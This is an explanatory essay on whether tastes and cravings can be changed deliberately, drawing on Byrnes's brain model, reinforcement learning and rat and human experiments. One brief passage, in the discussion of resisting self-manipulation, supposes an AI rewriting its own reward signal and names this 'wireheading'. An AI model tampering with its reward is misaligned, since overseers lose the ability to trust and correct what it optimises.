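Byrnes thinks that people can indirectly influence credit assignment, and that someone with enough self-awareness, mindfulness and planning could use this influence to turn hatred of a thing into liking. He compares this to crying. Most people can't cry on command the way they can wiggle a thumb, but Byrnes can bring on a few tears by imagining kittens shivering in the cold rain. The neurons that represent the kittens are part of his general understanding of the world, and he would use them to make sense of a real kitten in the rain. His crying predictor has also learned to respond to these neurons, so imagining the kittens sets it off.

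Summoning tears is easier than changing a taste, though. The person who imagines the kittens is using a predictor as it already is, and the tears need to last only as long as the image. Ruth has to retrain a predictor, which requires a prediction error. Byrnes gives no method for this, but his model implies at least two ways in which thought could produce such an error.

The first relies on the fact that thoughts can trigger reward in his model. The innate circuits respond to all the predictors' scores, so a vivid thought of being admired can be rewarding even when nothing has happened. Ruth could bite into an olive and picture her mother-in-law's delight while the taste is still in her mind. If the picture gives her enough pleasure, the circuits will override the low score while she is still thinking about the olive. The timing is delicate, because if picturing the delight makes her stop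 thinking about the olive, the olive gets no credit.

Ruth could also move from one thought to another without eating anything. When her thoughts change and no override occurs, the model uses the later thought's score as the correct answer for the earlier one. If she thinks of an olive, at −4, and then of a terrace in Greece, at +3, the olive's value rises to −4 + 0.2 × (3 + 4) = −2.6. If she thinks of them in the opposite order, the terrace drops from +3 to +1.6, and repeating that order enough times could spoil her daydream. This calculation shows what the learning rule implies, but it isn't evidence that people's dislikes shift in this way. Eating a real olive that still yielded −4 would also start to reverse the gain.

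Byrnes also argues that evolution would have favored brains that make such manipulation difficult. The innate circuits and the predictors together estimate how well an animal is doing, by standards that helped its ancestors survive and reproduce. The cortex searches for thoughts that score well, and this search will find ways to distort the scoring as well as ways to do better. An animal that could easily make itself feel good about going hungry would leave few descendants. Byrnes therefore expects the predictors to learn from the innate circuits, regardless of what the animal wants them to learn. As an example, he recalls crying when his boss yelled at him, although he very much didn't want to.

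This argument gives a reason to expect resistance but doesn't show how much. A bitter taste can signal poison, so an animal that made itself stop disliking one could be poisoned. But people have to learn what is safe to eat from those around them, and a person whose tastes never changed would have trouble living on an unfamiliar diet. An AI that could rewrite its own predictors or its reward signal wouldn't need any of these mental tricks. AI researchers call rewriting the reward signal "wireheading".

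### Why willpower gives out

If Ruth could always hold on to an appealing thought about olives, she could always get herself to eat one. In *Rooting Out Free Will Intuitions*, Byrnes describes willpower as holding on to a thought in this way. He gives the example of someone lying in bed who has a train to catch. The thought "myself getting up" and the feeling of the soft pillow both have positive valence. The person applies willpower by using voluntary attention to keep the thought of getting up so firmly in mind that the feeling of the pillow can't displace it.

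That would work every time if controlling attention took no effort. Byrnes proposes that people have an innate drive to avoid controlling their attention, so the more effort they use to hold a thought in place, the worse the thought seems. The effect varies with mood and tiredness.

Suppose the thought of joining in with the family has a value of +3 for Ruth, and she needs four units of attention to keep the bitterness out of her mind. On a good day each unit subtracts 0.5 from that value, so the net value is +1 and she eats the olive. After a bad day at work each unit subtracts 1, so the net value is −1 and she starts thinking about something else. She could use less attention, but then she would start thinking about the bitterness.

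Byrnes thinks the penalty for concentrating exists because stray thoughts and distractions are often useful, so an animal that shuts them out loses something. He doesn't think it reflects a shortage of energy. The whole brain runs on about 20 watts, and concentrating changes that by a small fraction at most, whereas running can use hundreds of watts. He calls the innate drive a hypothesis. The brainstem could in principle receive a signal showing how much a person is controlling their attention, but he doesn't think anyone has run an experiment to look for it.

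The same post explains why people seem to use willpower for the desires they endorse and rarely for the ones they disown. A smoker who is trying to quit may reach for a cigarette without thinking, but an elaborate plan to smoke is harder to sustain. If she considered visiting a friend who smokes so that the smell would break her resolve, she would have to think about herself breaking it, and that thought is unpleasant enough to end the planning. This gives second-order desires a practical advantage that Frankfurt didn't discuss. Ruth can plan for years to become someone who likes olives, while her aversion leads only to quick tactics such as hiding them under her bread. Byrnes traces the wish to be a certain kind of person to innate drives too, including a drive to be liked and admired, and not to some higher source.

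Ruth can use willpower to make herself eat an olive, which gives her innate circuits something to respond to. But the effort may also keep her from learning to like olives. If it feels bad while she is thinking about the olive, her brain should attribute some of that feeling to the olive. Suppose a dinner would be worth +2, but the effort of eating the olives subtracts 3. The reward is then −1, and V levels off at −1 without crossing zero. Elster suspected that people can't reach some states by trying hard for them, and in this model the unpleasantness of trying would be one reason.

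### Reading about cocaine and rehearsing in the head

Byrnes has never taken cocaine. He is confident from what he has read that it would give him very intense feelings, yet the thought of taking it barely moves him. He explains that reading a neuroscience paper improves his understanding of cocaine but doesn't produce the rush of pleasure that credit assignment would need to update his brain's predictors. He says this is why people become addicted to cocaine after using it and not after reading about it.

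Ruth has the same gap with olives. She has known for years that they are good for her, but this hasn't made them appealing. Information can still work indirectly, by connecting a thing to something a person already values, which then supplies the appeal. A teenager who reads that his favourite musicians used cocaine might feel some pull towards it because he wants to be like them. Similarly, Ruth might find olives more appealing after learning that a grandmother she adored used to grow them.

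Some artificial learners don't have this gap. Around 1990, the computer scientist Richard Sutton introduced Dyna, an architecture that learns from both real and simulated experience. After each real action, a Dyna agent updates its learned values and its model of the world, which records the reward and new situation that followed. It then picks actions it has tried before, looks up their predicted results in the model, and updates its learned values as if those results had just happened. In a maze example from the textbook Sutton wrote with Andrew Barto, an agent took about 25 attempts to find a nearly ideal route without simulated steps, and about three with fifty simulated steps for every real one.

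If Ruth learned only in this way, each imagined olive would return −4, because she can draw only on olives she has eaten. But rehearsal can also spread the effects of new information. If her father-in-law promised her a trip to Greece for finishing the bowl, the promise would change her model. By going over the dinner in her head, she could then pass that change on to her learned values and find the dinner more appealing before she had eaten anything.

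A Dyna agent can also get stuck in a way that resembles a lifelong dislike. In another of the textbook's mazes, a shortcut opens after the agent has learned a longer route. The basic agent never finds it, because its model still has a wall there and planning with that model never leads it to check. Someone who last ate an olive at age seven, and disliked it, has a similar problem, because she can't find out whether she would like olives now by thinking about the one she remembers. Sutton's remedy for the agent was to add a bonus for actions it hasn't tried for a long time.

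Dyna and Byrnes's model predict different effects from reading about cocaine. If a Dyna agent could read, and reading led its model to include an enormous reward for taking cocaine, simulated doses would raise the drug's learned value until the agent sought it out. People generally don't develop cravings for a drug by reading about it, so either written information doesn't enter their simulations as reward, or simulated reward affects them much less than real reward. Simulated reward does appear to have some effect, since participants who only imagined meeting certain people came to rate them as more likeable. This is consistent with Byrnes's claim, which is only that hearsay doesn't change learned values strongly.

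### If goals define reward

Byrnes assumes that innate circuits determine what counts as reward. In *Where does value come from?* (2019), Juechems and Summerfield question whether that is enough to explain human motivation. Unlike a video game, nature does not award points, so an animal's brain has to work out what the taste of an apple or the warmth of an embrace is worth. Innate mechanisms may do this for things that satisfy hunger and thirst, but people also work hard to climb mountains and finish puzzles. Juechems and Summerfield propose that reward is progress towards a goal, and that people learn new goals.

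Their theory extends an old idea about bodily needs, in which an animal is driven to close the gap between its current state and a desired one. They represent a person's state as a position on several scales, such as hydration, financial security and social standing, with a desired point on each. If δ is the overall distance between where the person is and where she wants to be, then

reward = δ before − δ after

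Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Ruth cares about belonging to the family and about having a pleasant taste in her mouth. She wants both at 10, and she starts dinner with belonging at 4 and taste at 10. Her distance from the goal is √(6² + 0²) = 6. Eating an olive raises belonging to 7 and lowers taste to 8, so the distance falls to √(3² + 2²), or about 3.6. Her reward is the reduction in distance, about +2.4. If she cared only about taste, the same olive would have increased the distance from 0 to 2, for a reward of −2.

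If this theory is right and people can choose their goals, Ruth has more control over her rewards than Byrnes's model implies. She could adopt the goal of belonging, or of becoming someone who eats olives, and each olive would become rewarding because it brought her closer to that goal. But Juechems and Summerfield say they don't know how people come to have goals. They can't explain the choice by the reward people expect, because in their theory the reward depends on already having the goal. They suggest that some goals derive from simpler needs and others from friends or advertising, and that the process is probably partly arbitrary.

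In the most direct test of the theory discussed in the paper, people stocked a virtual zoo with lions and elephants. They earned money according to whichever animal they had fewer of, so it paid to keep the numbers even. Activity in one part of the frontal cortex tracked how much each choice evened out the numbers, regardless of the total number of animals. This suggests that the brain can register progress towards a goal that an experimenter has just invented. But the paper notes that both animals were ultimately converted into money, which the participants presumably wanted already, and the experiment gives no sign that anyone came to like the animals themselves.

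They also concede that liking alone drives some behaviour. Animals keep eating after experimenters put food directly into their stomachs, and hungry animals drink water sweetened with saccharin, which has no nutritional value. Ruth's dislike of the bitterness of olives looks like the same kind of case, because it began in childhood, long before she had any goal involving olives.

Byrnes argues that goals can't be the only source of reward. One could ask a hunger striker why she cares about freedom and not about ironing the wrinkles out of banknotes, then ask why she cares about whatever she answers. The questions end only when something simply feels good or bad to her, and Byrnes holds that an innate drive must explain that feeling. Juechems and Summerfield could accept this for the most basic goals and still maintain that once someone has a goal, it generates reward of its own.

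Songbirds show how learned goals and innate drives could fit together. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and then practises it thousands of times. According to Asterisk, the young bird's dopamine neurons respond to whether each note was closer to or further from the memorised song. The target is learned, as in Juechems and Summerfield's theory, but the urge to match it is innate, and the bird presumably can't choose a different one.

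The two theories still differ on whether simply adopting a goal makes progress towards it rewarding. In Byrnes's model, it does so only if the thought of reaching the goal already appeals to the person. The thought of becoming an olive eater appeals to Ruth, so both theories predict that she could get some satisfaction from working towards it. Their predictions would differ for someone who adopted the same goal for no reason.

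Even if the goal theory is right, the satisfaction might not last. Suppose Ruth resolves to eat thirty olives in thirty days and enjoys crossing off each one. Each olive brings her closer to her goal, and the thirtieth completes it. The resolution would then give her no reason to enjoy another olive, so she would have to like the taste or have some other goal that eating it served.

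## Animal experiments on sudden and slow changes in liking

By the learning rule behind Ruth's numbers, a dislike fades a little with each good experience, so it can't become an attraction overnight. Yet Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, describe rats that made this change with no good experience at all. (This is Mike Robinson. Terry Robinson co-wrote the addiction review with Berridge.)

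### Salt water and the metal lever

Twelve rats took part in the behavioural tests. Each had a thin tube leading into its mouth, because rats will rarely drink water as salty as the experiment required. In training, a metal lever slid out of the wall with a sound, and eight seconds later the rats received a squirt of water three times as salty as the sea, which made them gape in disgust. A different lever and sound came before sugar water, and nothing followed a third lever. Pressing the levers had no effect. After at least fifty rounds of training, the rats nibbled the sugar lever but turned away from the salt lever, sometimes staying right against the opposite wall.

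One night the experimenters injected the rats with two drugs that produce the bodily signals of severe salt shortage, a state these rats had never experienced. The next day the levers came out without any squirts. The rats went to the salt lever the first time it appeared, then sniffed, grasped and gnawed it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day, although none of them had yet tasted salt water in this state. Their behaviour towards the other two levers stayed the same, so the drugs had not simply made them livelier. Robinson and Berridge allow that practice with the sugar lever may have helped the rats to find a piece of metal attractive, but that alone would have made the third lever attractive too.

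Approaching a lever is evidence of wanting, so the experimenters measured the rats' liking by scoring their face and paw movements on slow-motion video. More than 80% of the rats licked their lips or paws towards the end of the salt lever's appearance, as they would for a pleasant taste. When the squirts resumed later that day, the rats showed forty times as many signs of enjoyment as on any earlier day. Their signs of disgust fell by more than half but did not disappear. Tasting the salt water did not make the lever any more attractive.

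The change lasted about as long as the salt shortage. When the rats had free access to a milder salt solution, they drank about 21 millilitres on the first night, compared with less than 3 normally, and their intake returned to normal over the next two to five days. The experimenters then showed them the levers again without squirts, and the salt lever once more partly repelled them. The rats had not tasted the strong solution since the day they enjoyed it, so no new bad experience can explain the reversal.

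The experimenters measured brain activity in 21 other rats, divided among four conditions, using Fos, a protein that neurons make after they have been active. In salt-depleted rats that saw the salt lever, Fos was about 1,700% above normal in one part of the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward, and more than 450% above normal in a midbrain region that contains dopamine neurons. Depletion without the lever produced smaller increases in fewer places. These groups were small, and the increase in one frontal region mentioned in the paper's summary was not statistically significant. Fos also doesn't show which activity causes the attraction. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that dopamine neurons respond to salt differently when the body lacks it, but that blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens left the appetite for salt unchanged.

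### Food whose value a rat has to relearn

The psychologists Bernard Balleine and Anthony Dickinson found that some rats fail to make a much easier adjustment, which is to work less for a food when they are well fed. *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst* (Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson, 1992) describes an experiment in which Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for food pellets. Before training, half of the rats had eaten the pellets when well fed. After training, he let some of the rats eat until they were full, then tested the rats with the lever without giving any pellets. Well-fed rats that had only ever eaten the pellets when hungry pressed as often as hungry rats did, while those that had already eaten them when well fed pressed less.

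Balleine and Dickinson call the missing step incentive learning, or learning what a food or drink is worth in a given bodily state by consuming it in that state. Lopez and colleagues tested this again with thirst, using 32 rats in four equal groups. Each rat first sampled a sweet or starchy drink, either when thirsty or when not, and then learned to press a lever for it while thirsty. The table shows how much the rats pressed in a final test without any drink, compared with their last training session.

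| State when first sampling the drink | State in the final test | Presses, as a share of last training session |
|---|---|---|
| Thirsty | Not thirsty | 107% |
| Not thirsty | Not thirsty | 40% |
| Thirsty | Thirsty | 53% |
| Not thirsty | Thirsty | 66% |

Only the rats that had sampled the drink when they weren't thirsty, and weren't thirsty during the test, pressed reliably less than the rest. In a further experiment, 24 rats pressed a lever for one drink and pulled a chain for another. When they were no longer thirsty, they cut back mainly on the action that had earned the drink they had already sampled when not thirsty. This suggests they had learned about that particular drink rather than just becoming lazier. *Motivational control after extended instrumental training* repeated the hunger result with food pellets and found that the size of the effect depended on how much training the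 rats had received.

The rats' liking for food probably kept pace with their hunger in these experiments. Lopez and colleagues cite evidence that rats show more signs of enjoying food when they are hungry, so a well-fed rat would presumably have enjoyed a pellet less if one had arrived. It kept working because it had learned the value of pressing when it was hungry. Byrnes sees the same thing in his children, who get grumpy rather than hungry after missing a meal and are astonished at the first bite.

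### How both results can be true

Balleine's apparatus happened to require two actions. After pressing the lever, a rat had to walk to the food tray and push open a flap. Rats trained hungry and tested full kept pressing the lever but seldom opened the flap, so being full immediately reduced only the second action. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes a deliberate test of this, in which rats had to perform two actions to get a pellet. Once full, they did less of the second action straight away, but they did less of the first only if they had eaten pellets since becoming full.

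Byrnes bases his explanation in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* on this difference between near and distant outcomes. The salt lever triggers a learned forecast of a salty taste whether or not the rat is depleted, but the innate circuits respond differently when the body is short of salt, treating imminent salt as good. Byrnes proposes that forecasts of specific bodily events fade quickly when a few seconds or a few extra steps separate a thought from its outcome. A rat at the food lever is too far from eating to trigger these forecasts strongly, so the innate circuits receive little sign that food is coming. The forecast of valence extends to more distant outcomes, but the rat learned it while hungry.

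In an experiment that Dickinson and a colleague published in 1983, rats that had to work for salt also failed to connect the action with its new value. This is evidence against the idea that salt is a special case because a shortage can kill. In Byrnes's simplified description, rats lived for a time with salt water behind one door and plain water behind another. One door opened by itself now and then, and the other opened when the rat pressed a lever. The experimenters later made the rats crave salt and kept both doors shut. Rats whose lever had produced salt water then pressed no more than rats whose lever had produced plain water. Both groups pressed more if they had tasted more salt water in training. Byrnes suggests that the rats had come to associate the cage with salt, and that being in it excited them into doing whatever came to mind.

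Dayan and Berridge (2014) argue in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning* that the rat must have learned that the lever means salt in particular, as well as storing a value for the lever. If it had stored only the value, that value would be negative, and the rat would have no basis for changing it when short of salt. Knowing that the lever means salt, the rat can take its body's present state into account and arrive at a value it has never experienced. With worked-for food, by contrast, the rat may rely on its memory of how good the food was, and it needs to taste the food again to update that memory.

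In one version of an earlier formula from Berridge and colleagues, the pull of a cue depends on its learned value plus the logarithm of κ, a number that represents the state of the body. In the normal state κ is 1, so its logarithm is 0 and the learned value is unchanged. If the salt lever had a value of −4 and depletion raised log κ to 6, the pull would become +2. Dayan and Berridge point out that this formula describes the jump but doesn't explain how the brain computes it. To apply κ to the salt lever but not the sugar lever, the brain must already have identified which lever signals salt. They said in 2014 that nobody had yet worked out a full procedure.

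They also leave open a rival explanation by the neuroscientist Nathaniel Daw and colleagues. On this account, the well-fed rat can already work out that the food is worth less, but it is unsure of the answer because the state is new to it. Its habit of pressing involves no such uncertainty, so the rat keeps pressing until it tastes the food and becomes sure. Drug studies give some support to the view that two separate processes are at work. *Differential dependence of Pavlovian incentive motivation and instrumental incentive learning processes* (Wassum, Ostlund and colleagues, 2011) found that a dopamine-blocking drug stopped a cue for food from making rats work harder. Dayan and Berridge cite evidence that incentive learning proceeds normally under such drugs.

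Byrnes objects to describing the innate response to salt as part of the rat's model of the world. The dispute is partly about words, but it also bears on which other dislikes could flip in this way. If a separate rule evolved for each bodily need, there may be one for salt and none for olives. He also thinks the salt result may be less clear than it looks. Ordinary rat food is a little salty, and the rats may sometimes have been slightly short of salt, so they could have generalised from mild experiences of salt tasting good. Similarly, rats adjusted at once in a version of the thirst experiment that used very dilute sugar water, perhaps because it tasted like the plain water they had drunk when thirsty all their lives.

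The sudden effect also occurs in ordinary states, such as being full. In *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release*, Robke, Arbab and colleagues (2024) measured dopamine in rats that had learned that a signal predicted food. After the rats had eaten their fill, the signal triggered less dopamine release, even though it had not been paired with food again.

### A liking that one illness destroys

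A single bout of nausea can create a dislike for a taste that preceded it, an effect called conditioned taste aversion. The American psychologist John Garcia and colleagues demonstrated it in rats that liked saccharin-sweetened water but became averse to it after the researchers paired it with a dose of gamma radiation. Dickinson had a similar experience on holiday in Sicily. He ate watermelon one afternoon, drank too much wine and vomited that evening. The next morning he was thirsty and went to find more watermelon, but he began to feel nauseous when he saw the stalls and gagged when he put the fruit in his mouth. He presumably knew the wine was to blame, but the watermelon disgusted him anyway.

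His walk to the stalls fits a two-step account that Balleine and colleagues derive from Garcia's work. Illness first links the taste to sickness, but the animal has no sign of this link until it tastes the food again. It then feels disgust and learns that the food is no longer worth seeking. To test the account, they trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order for a sugar solution. They then gave half the rats a nausea-inducing injection immediately and the other half the same injection six hours later. The next day, with no sugar available, the rats injected immediately did less of the second action than the others but just as much of the first. In a second experiment, rats that tasted the sugar again after the illness did less of the first action too. The psychologist Robert Rescorla had seen rats cut back without a second taste, but his rats didn't have to open a flap between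 pressing the lever and getting the food.

Illness makes animals dislike a taste only under certain conditions. Earlier work had found no loss of value when the injection came after six hours, so the rats injected at that delay served as the comparison group. In *A neural mechanism for learning from delayed postingestive feedback*, researchers artificially activated brainstem neurons that signal sickness, starting thirty minutes after an animal had consumed a flavour. This created an aversion to a new flavour but not to a familiar one. *Ingestion-activated CGRP neurons control learning but not satiety* found that silencing neurons of the same type only while the animal was drinking prevented the aversion from forming.

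Taste aversion meets two of the tests that the salt experiment meets only in part. The pleasure changes, as the rats' gaping and Dickinson's gagging indicate, and the change outlasts the illness because the animal has learned something. In people, the aversion may also spread to the thought of the food. Byrnes added to his post in January 2026 that after Dickinson gagged on the watermelon, the idea of eating one would probably have made his stomach churn.

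### Changing a taste on purpose

The salt experiment shows that a strong dislike can turn into liking without relearning. But the body's need for salt reversed the dislike, and on Byrnes's account the rat's expectation of salt was the same before and after. The reversal also doesn't seem to require much thought. Dayan and Berridge cite rats that still changed their response to signals for salt after surgeons had removed the neocortex. Taste aversion can occur in even simpler brains, since *Brain Signaling of Indispensable Amino Acid Deficiency* notes that researchers have found it in snails and a land slug.

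These experiments don't show that deliberate thought cannot change liking, because nobody can ask one group of rats to think of salt as refreshing and compare them with a group that doesn't. An experimenter could give rats a lever that triggers a craving for salt and see whether they press it when they have only salt water to drink. But a rat that pressed it might only be repeating an action that had once led to something pleasant, so its behavior wouldn't show whether it had any desire about its own desires. The same doubt applies to mice that learn to raise their own dopamine.

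Ruth can make such a plan knowingly, and she might even be able to use the salt result. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* describes rats that had tasted salt mixed into a bitter or sour liquid. When they were later depleted of salt, they sought out and drank the bitter or sour liquid even without salt in it. Cured olives are bitter and salty, so a severe shortage of salt might make Ruth crave them. But depleting herself of salt would be dangerous, and if she is like the rats, the craving would be gone within the week. Arriving at dinner hungry would be safer, but any olives she enjoyed that way would mainly teach her how much she values olives when she is hungry.

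## Experiments that instruct people to change their cravings

Experimenters can ask people, unlike rats, to think about a food in a particular way and then report how much they want it. The American psychologist Walter Mischel used such instructions to study patience. As Maier and Hare recount in *BOLD activity during emotion reappraisal positively correlates with dietary self-control success* (2020), people were better at putting off a reward when they imagined tempting food as an abstract picture. Later studies, some co-authored by Mischel, examined the craving itself.

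### Craving on instruction

In *Regulation of Craving by Cognitive Strategies in Cigarette Smokers*, Kober, Kross and colleagues (2009) developed a task that researchers still use. They showed photographs of food and cigarettes to 20 heavy smokers, 22 light smokers and 20 non-smokers. With each photograph, participants thought either about the short-term consequences of consuming the item, such as enjoying the taste, or about the long-term consequences of consuming it regularly, such as lung cancer, which is a form of reappraisal. They then rated their desire for the item on a five-point scale. Participants reported weaker food cravings when they thought about the long-term consequences.

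Kober, Mende-Siedlecki and colleagues then scanned smokers' brains during the task (*Prefrontal–striatal pathway underlies cognitive regulation of craving*, 2010). The 21 smokers reduced their cravings for cigarettes and for food by about one-third each, according to Live Science's *Smokers' Brains Can Control Cravings*. Activity rose in parts of the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, that people also use to control their emotions. It fell in the ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens. Statistically, this fall fully accounted for the relationship between activity at the side of the prefrontal cortex and reported craving. The pattern is what we would expect if the prefrontal cortex reduced activity in the striatum and so weakened the craving, but correlations can't establish that order of events.

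Other experiments have supported the basic result. Nickel‐Grenke, Wüllhorst and colleagues (2026), in *Regulation of Craving*, repeated the task with 68 men who smoked at least eight cigarettes a day and had agreed not to smoke or eat for three hours. Their craving was much lower when they thought about long-term harm. The average difference was 1.78 times its standard deviation across participants, which usually means that nearly everyone reported less craving. Thirty-three of the men had first held a forearm in icy water, after the experimenters falsely told them they were being closely watched for signs of pain. The stress did not affect how well they controlled their cravings, which is encouraging because stress often contributes to relapse. *Study protocol of a pilot randomized controlled trial*, published in 2025 for a cannabis trial, cites similar laboratory findings for people who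 use cocaine and opioids.

However, the gap doesn't show how much thinking about harm lowers craving, because thinking about pleasure may raise it. Nickel‐Grenke and colleagues acknowledge that their task needed a condition in which participants simply looked at the pictures. They cite a study of cocaine users in which dwelling on the drug's immediate effects raised craving above its ordinary level. Part of the one-third reduction in the 2010 experiment may therefore also reflect craving that was raised by thinking about pleasure.

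Hutcherson, Plassmann and colleagues (2012) included the missing comparison in *Cognitive Regulation during Decision Making Shifts Behavioral Control*. Participants responded naturally to foods on 50 trials, used any strategy they liked to lower their craving on another 50, and used any strategy to raise it on another 50. They had four seconds to evaluate each food before bidding for it. Participants used their thoughts to both raise and lower their cravings.

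These results fit Byrnes's suggestion that the same thing can have different valences depending on how a person thinks about it. Thinking differently for a few seconds changed how strongly people wanted what was in the picture. But they answered while still following the instruction, so the change might have ended when they stopped.

### An hour after the instruction

Wilson, HajiHosseini and Hutcherson (2021) ask why, if people can change their lasting preferences by thinking, more of them haven't learned to dislike cookies and ice cream. Their experiment, reported in *Recruitment of dlPFC during dietary self-regulation predicts the transience of regulatory effects*, tested what remains after the effort stops. They recruited 64 people and analysed data from 50, because three withdrew and 11 moved their heads too much in the brain scanner.

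The participants fasted for three hours and then rated 270 pictures of food on a six-point scale from "strongly dislike" to "strongly like". The pictures showed 135 foods, from sweets and crisps to fruit and vegetables, each in a small and a large portion. In the scanner, participants saw every picture again for four seconds and indicated whether they would like to eat the food, on a four-point scale from a strong no to a strong yes.

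A new instruction appeared after every ten pictures. Participants had to respond naturally, think about the food's health benefits, or avoid any craving or emotional response to it. Each food appeared under only one instruction, and Wilson and colleagues assigned the foods so that each participant's initial ratings were similar across the three sets. About an hour after the task, participants rated all 270 pictures again, then rated each food for tastiness and healthiness.

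To find out what drove the answers in the scanner, Wilson and colleagues fitted an equation for each person under each instruction:

answer = b₀ + b₁ × tastiness + b₂ × healthiness

The answer rises by b₁ for each extra point of tastiness and by b₂ for each extra point of healthiness. The table gives the averages of these weights, along with the weight of healthiness on the change in liking an hour later.

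| Measure | Respond naturally | Think about health | Avoid craving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer in the scanner (1 = strong no, 4 = strong yes) | 2.3 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Weight of tastiness on the answer | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Weight of healthiness on the answer | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| Weight of healthiness on the later change in liking | 0.037 | 0.083 | 0.047 |

The health instruction changed the weights enough to reverse some choices. Suppose Ruth rates an olive 2 for tastiness and 6 for healthiness, and a cookie 6 for tastiness and 1 for healthiness. With the natural weights, the olive scores 0.95 points below the cookie, since 0.30 × (2 − 6) + 0.05 × (6 − 1) = −0.95. With the weights from the health instruction, the olive scores 0.48 above the cookie, even though her taste ratings are the same.

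Most of this shift had disappeared an hour later. Wilson and colleagues used a similar equation to predict how much each food's liking rating had changed, adjusting for its original rating because a food already at the top of the scale can't rise. Healthier foods gained more if participants had seen them under the health instruction, an effect that was small but statistically reliable. Compared with the natural instruction, the extra gain was 0.046 for each point of healthiness, or about 0.23 points between the least and most healthy foods on the scale. The health instruction had cut the influence of tastiness on choice by 40%, but an hour later Wilson and colleagues found no sign that its influence on liking differed between the three sets of foods.

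It is less certain that the instruction to avoid craving had a lasting effect. Participants' liking fell more, on average, for foods they had seen under this instruction than for the other foods. But the difference was no longer statistically significant when Wilson and colleagues controlled for tastiness, healthiness and the original ratings.

"Liking" also had an unusual meaning in this experiment. Wilson and colleagues told participants that it meant how much they would like to eat the food "right now", in the amount shown. This is closer to a measure of wanting than of pleasure. They distinguish it from tastiness because it can also reflect hunger or concern for health. After an hour of thinking about heart disease, Ruth might rate olives higher and still find them just as bitter.

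Participants rated tastiness only once, after the task, so the experiment can't show whether it had changed. They also rated it from pictures. At the end, the experimenters drew one scanner trial at random, and anyone who had said yes to that food ate it. Wilson and colleagues could have measured pleasure directly at that point, but they don't report asking anyone how the food tasted.

It's also unclear whether the small lingering effect required any self-control. *Incidental exposure to hedonic and healthy food features affects food preferences* (2021) describes people who came across pleasurable or healthy features of foods without being told to regulate their desires. Their preferences had still shifted a day later. When Wilson's participants saw a picture of spinach again, they may likewise have remembered recently thinking about its vitamins. Ruth could get that kind of benefit from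 reading an article about olives.

### Prefrontal activity and short-lived effects

Wilson and colleagues suspected that some effects fade because of the way people produce them. They focused on two areas of the prefrontal cortex. Activity in the ventromedial area usually tracks how much people value what they are choosing, while the dorsolateral area helps people direct their attention and behaviour towards a goal. They predicted that people who changed their ventromedial activity would show lasting changes in preference, because this area has many connections with regions involved in reward learning. They expected people who relied on the dorsolateral area to return to their old preferences once they stopped making an effort.

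The scans gave some support to the idea that the original valuation persists. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex tracked the tastiness of the food under all three instructions, but it predicted people's choices less well when they were trying to avoid craving, and perhaps when they were thinking about health. People seem to have kept registering that the food was tasty but let this influence their answers less, which would help explain why tastiness regained its influence within an hour.

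The evidence about who would show a lasting change is much weaker. Participants whose dorsolateral activity followed the instructions more closely tended to show smaller lingering effects, with correlations of −0.26 for avoiding craving and −0.25 for thinking about health. Differences in dorsolateral activity accounted for only about 6–7% of the variation between people. The p-values were 0.03 and 0.04, but Wilson and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which count only results in the predicted direction. With two-tailed tests, both would have been above the usual threshold of 0.05. Contrary to the other half of the prediction, ventromedial activity wasn't related to lasting change.

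One of the two correlations is also hard to interpret. The paper's title refers to recruitment of the dorsolateral area, but activity there fell when people tried to avoid craving. Kober and colleagues found in 2010 that dorsolateral activity rose as craving fell. Wilson and colleagues point out that they examined a somewhat different part of the area, and suggest that its parts have different functions.

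Reaction times were another hint that the temporary changes required effort. Participants took about a tenth of a second longer to answer when following either regulating instruction. Those who slowed most while avoiding craving also showed the largest drop in dorsolateral activity, but there was no such pattern with the health instruction.

### Training and later eating

Practising these ways of thinking might have more lasting results than following instructions once. Boswell, Sun and colleagues tested such training in six studies, reported in *Training in cognitive strategies reduces eating and improves food choice* (2018). The strategies lowered craving for unhealthy foods and raised it for healthy ones. After training, people ate 93 to 121 fewer calories, about as many as a banana contains. The training had an effect beyond that of framing the food in a certain way. Wilson and colleagues,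 who cite these studies, say the changes did not seem to depend on continued effort.

The calories are evidence that people chose differently, but they could have done so without enjoying the food any less. Craving is somewhat related to what people eat. *Brain Activity Associated With Regulating Food Cravings* (Giuliani, Cosme and colleagues, 2020) cites an analysis of many studies that found a correlation of 0.33 between people's reactions to food cues, including craving, and their later eating or weight. With a correlation of that size, people could still crave less and eat the same, or eat less of something they still crave.

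Giuliani and colleagues also followed 88 adults, many of them obese, for six months. Participants first chose the unhealthy food they craved most from a list that included chocolate, pizza and doughnuts. In a scanner, they viewed pictures of it and tried to reduce their craving by thinking of consequences such as stomach aches and weight gain. Giuliani and colleagues expected ventromedial activity during this task to predict healthier eating over the six months, but it didn't. Instead, greater activity in several prefrontal areas predicted a fall in how much healthy food people craved and ate. That result needs to be replicated, because at least about a third of participants had dropped out by six months and many analyses had too few people to be reliable.

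Their questionnaires did measure craving and liking separately. Over the six months, average craving for unhealthy foods fell from 2.47 to 2.16 on a five-point scale of frequency. Average liking for the same foods barely changed, from 2.70 to 2.61 on a four-point scale. The reappraisal session may not have caused either change, because everyone took part in it and had volunteered in the hope of eating better. Participants also answered from memory. Still, the results are consistent with people coming to crave such foods less often while enjoying them almost as much.

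Among smokers, weaker craving hasn't always led to quitting. *Randomized Trial of Mindfulness- and Reappraisal-Based Regulation of Craving Training* compared reappraisal training and mindfulness training with a control condition in daily smokers. Both reduced the craving triggered by smoking cues, but quit rates were low in all groups and did not differ between them.

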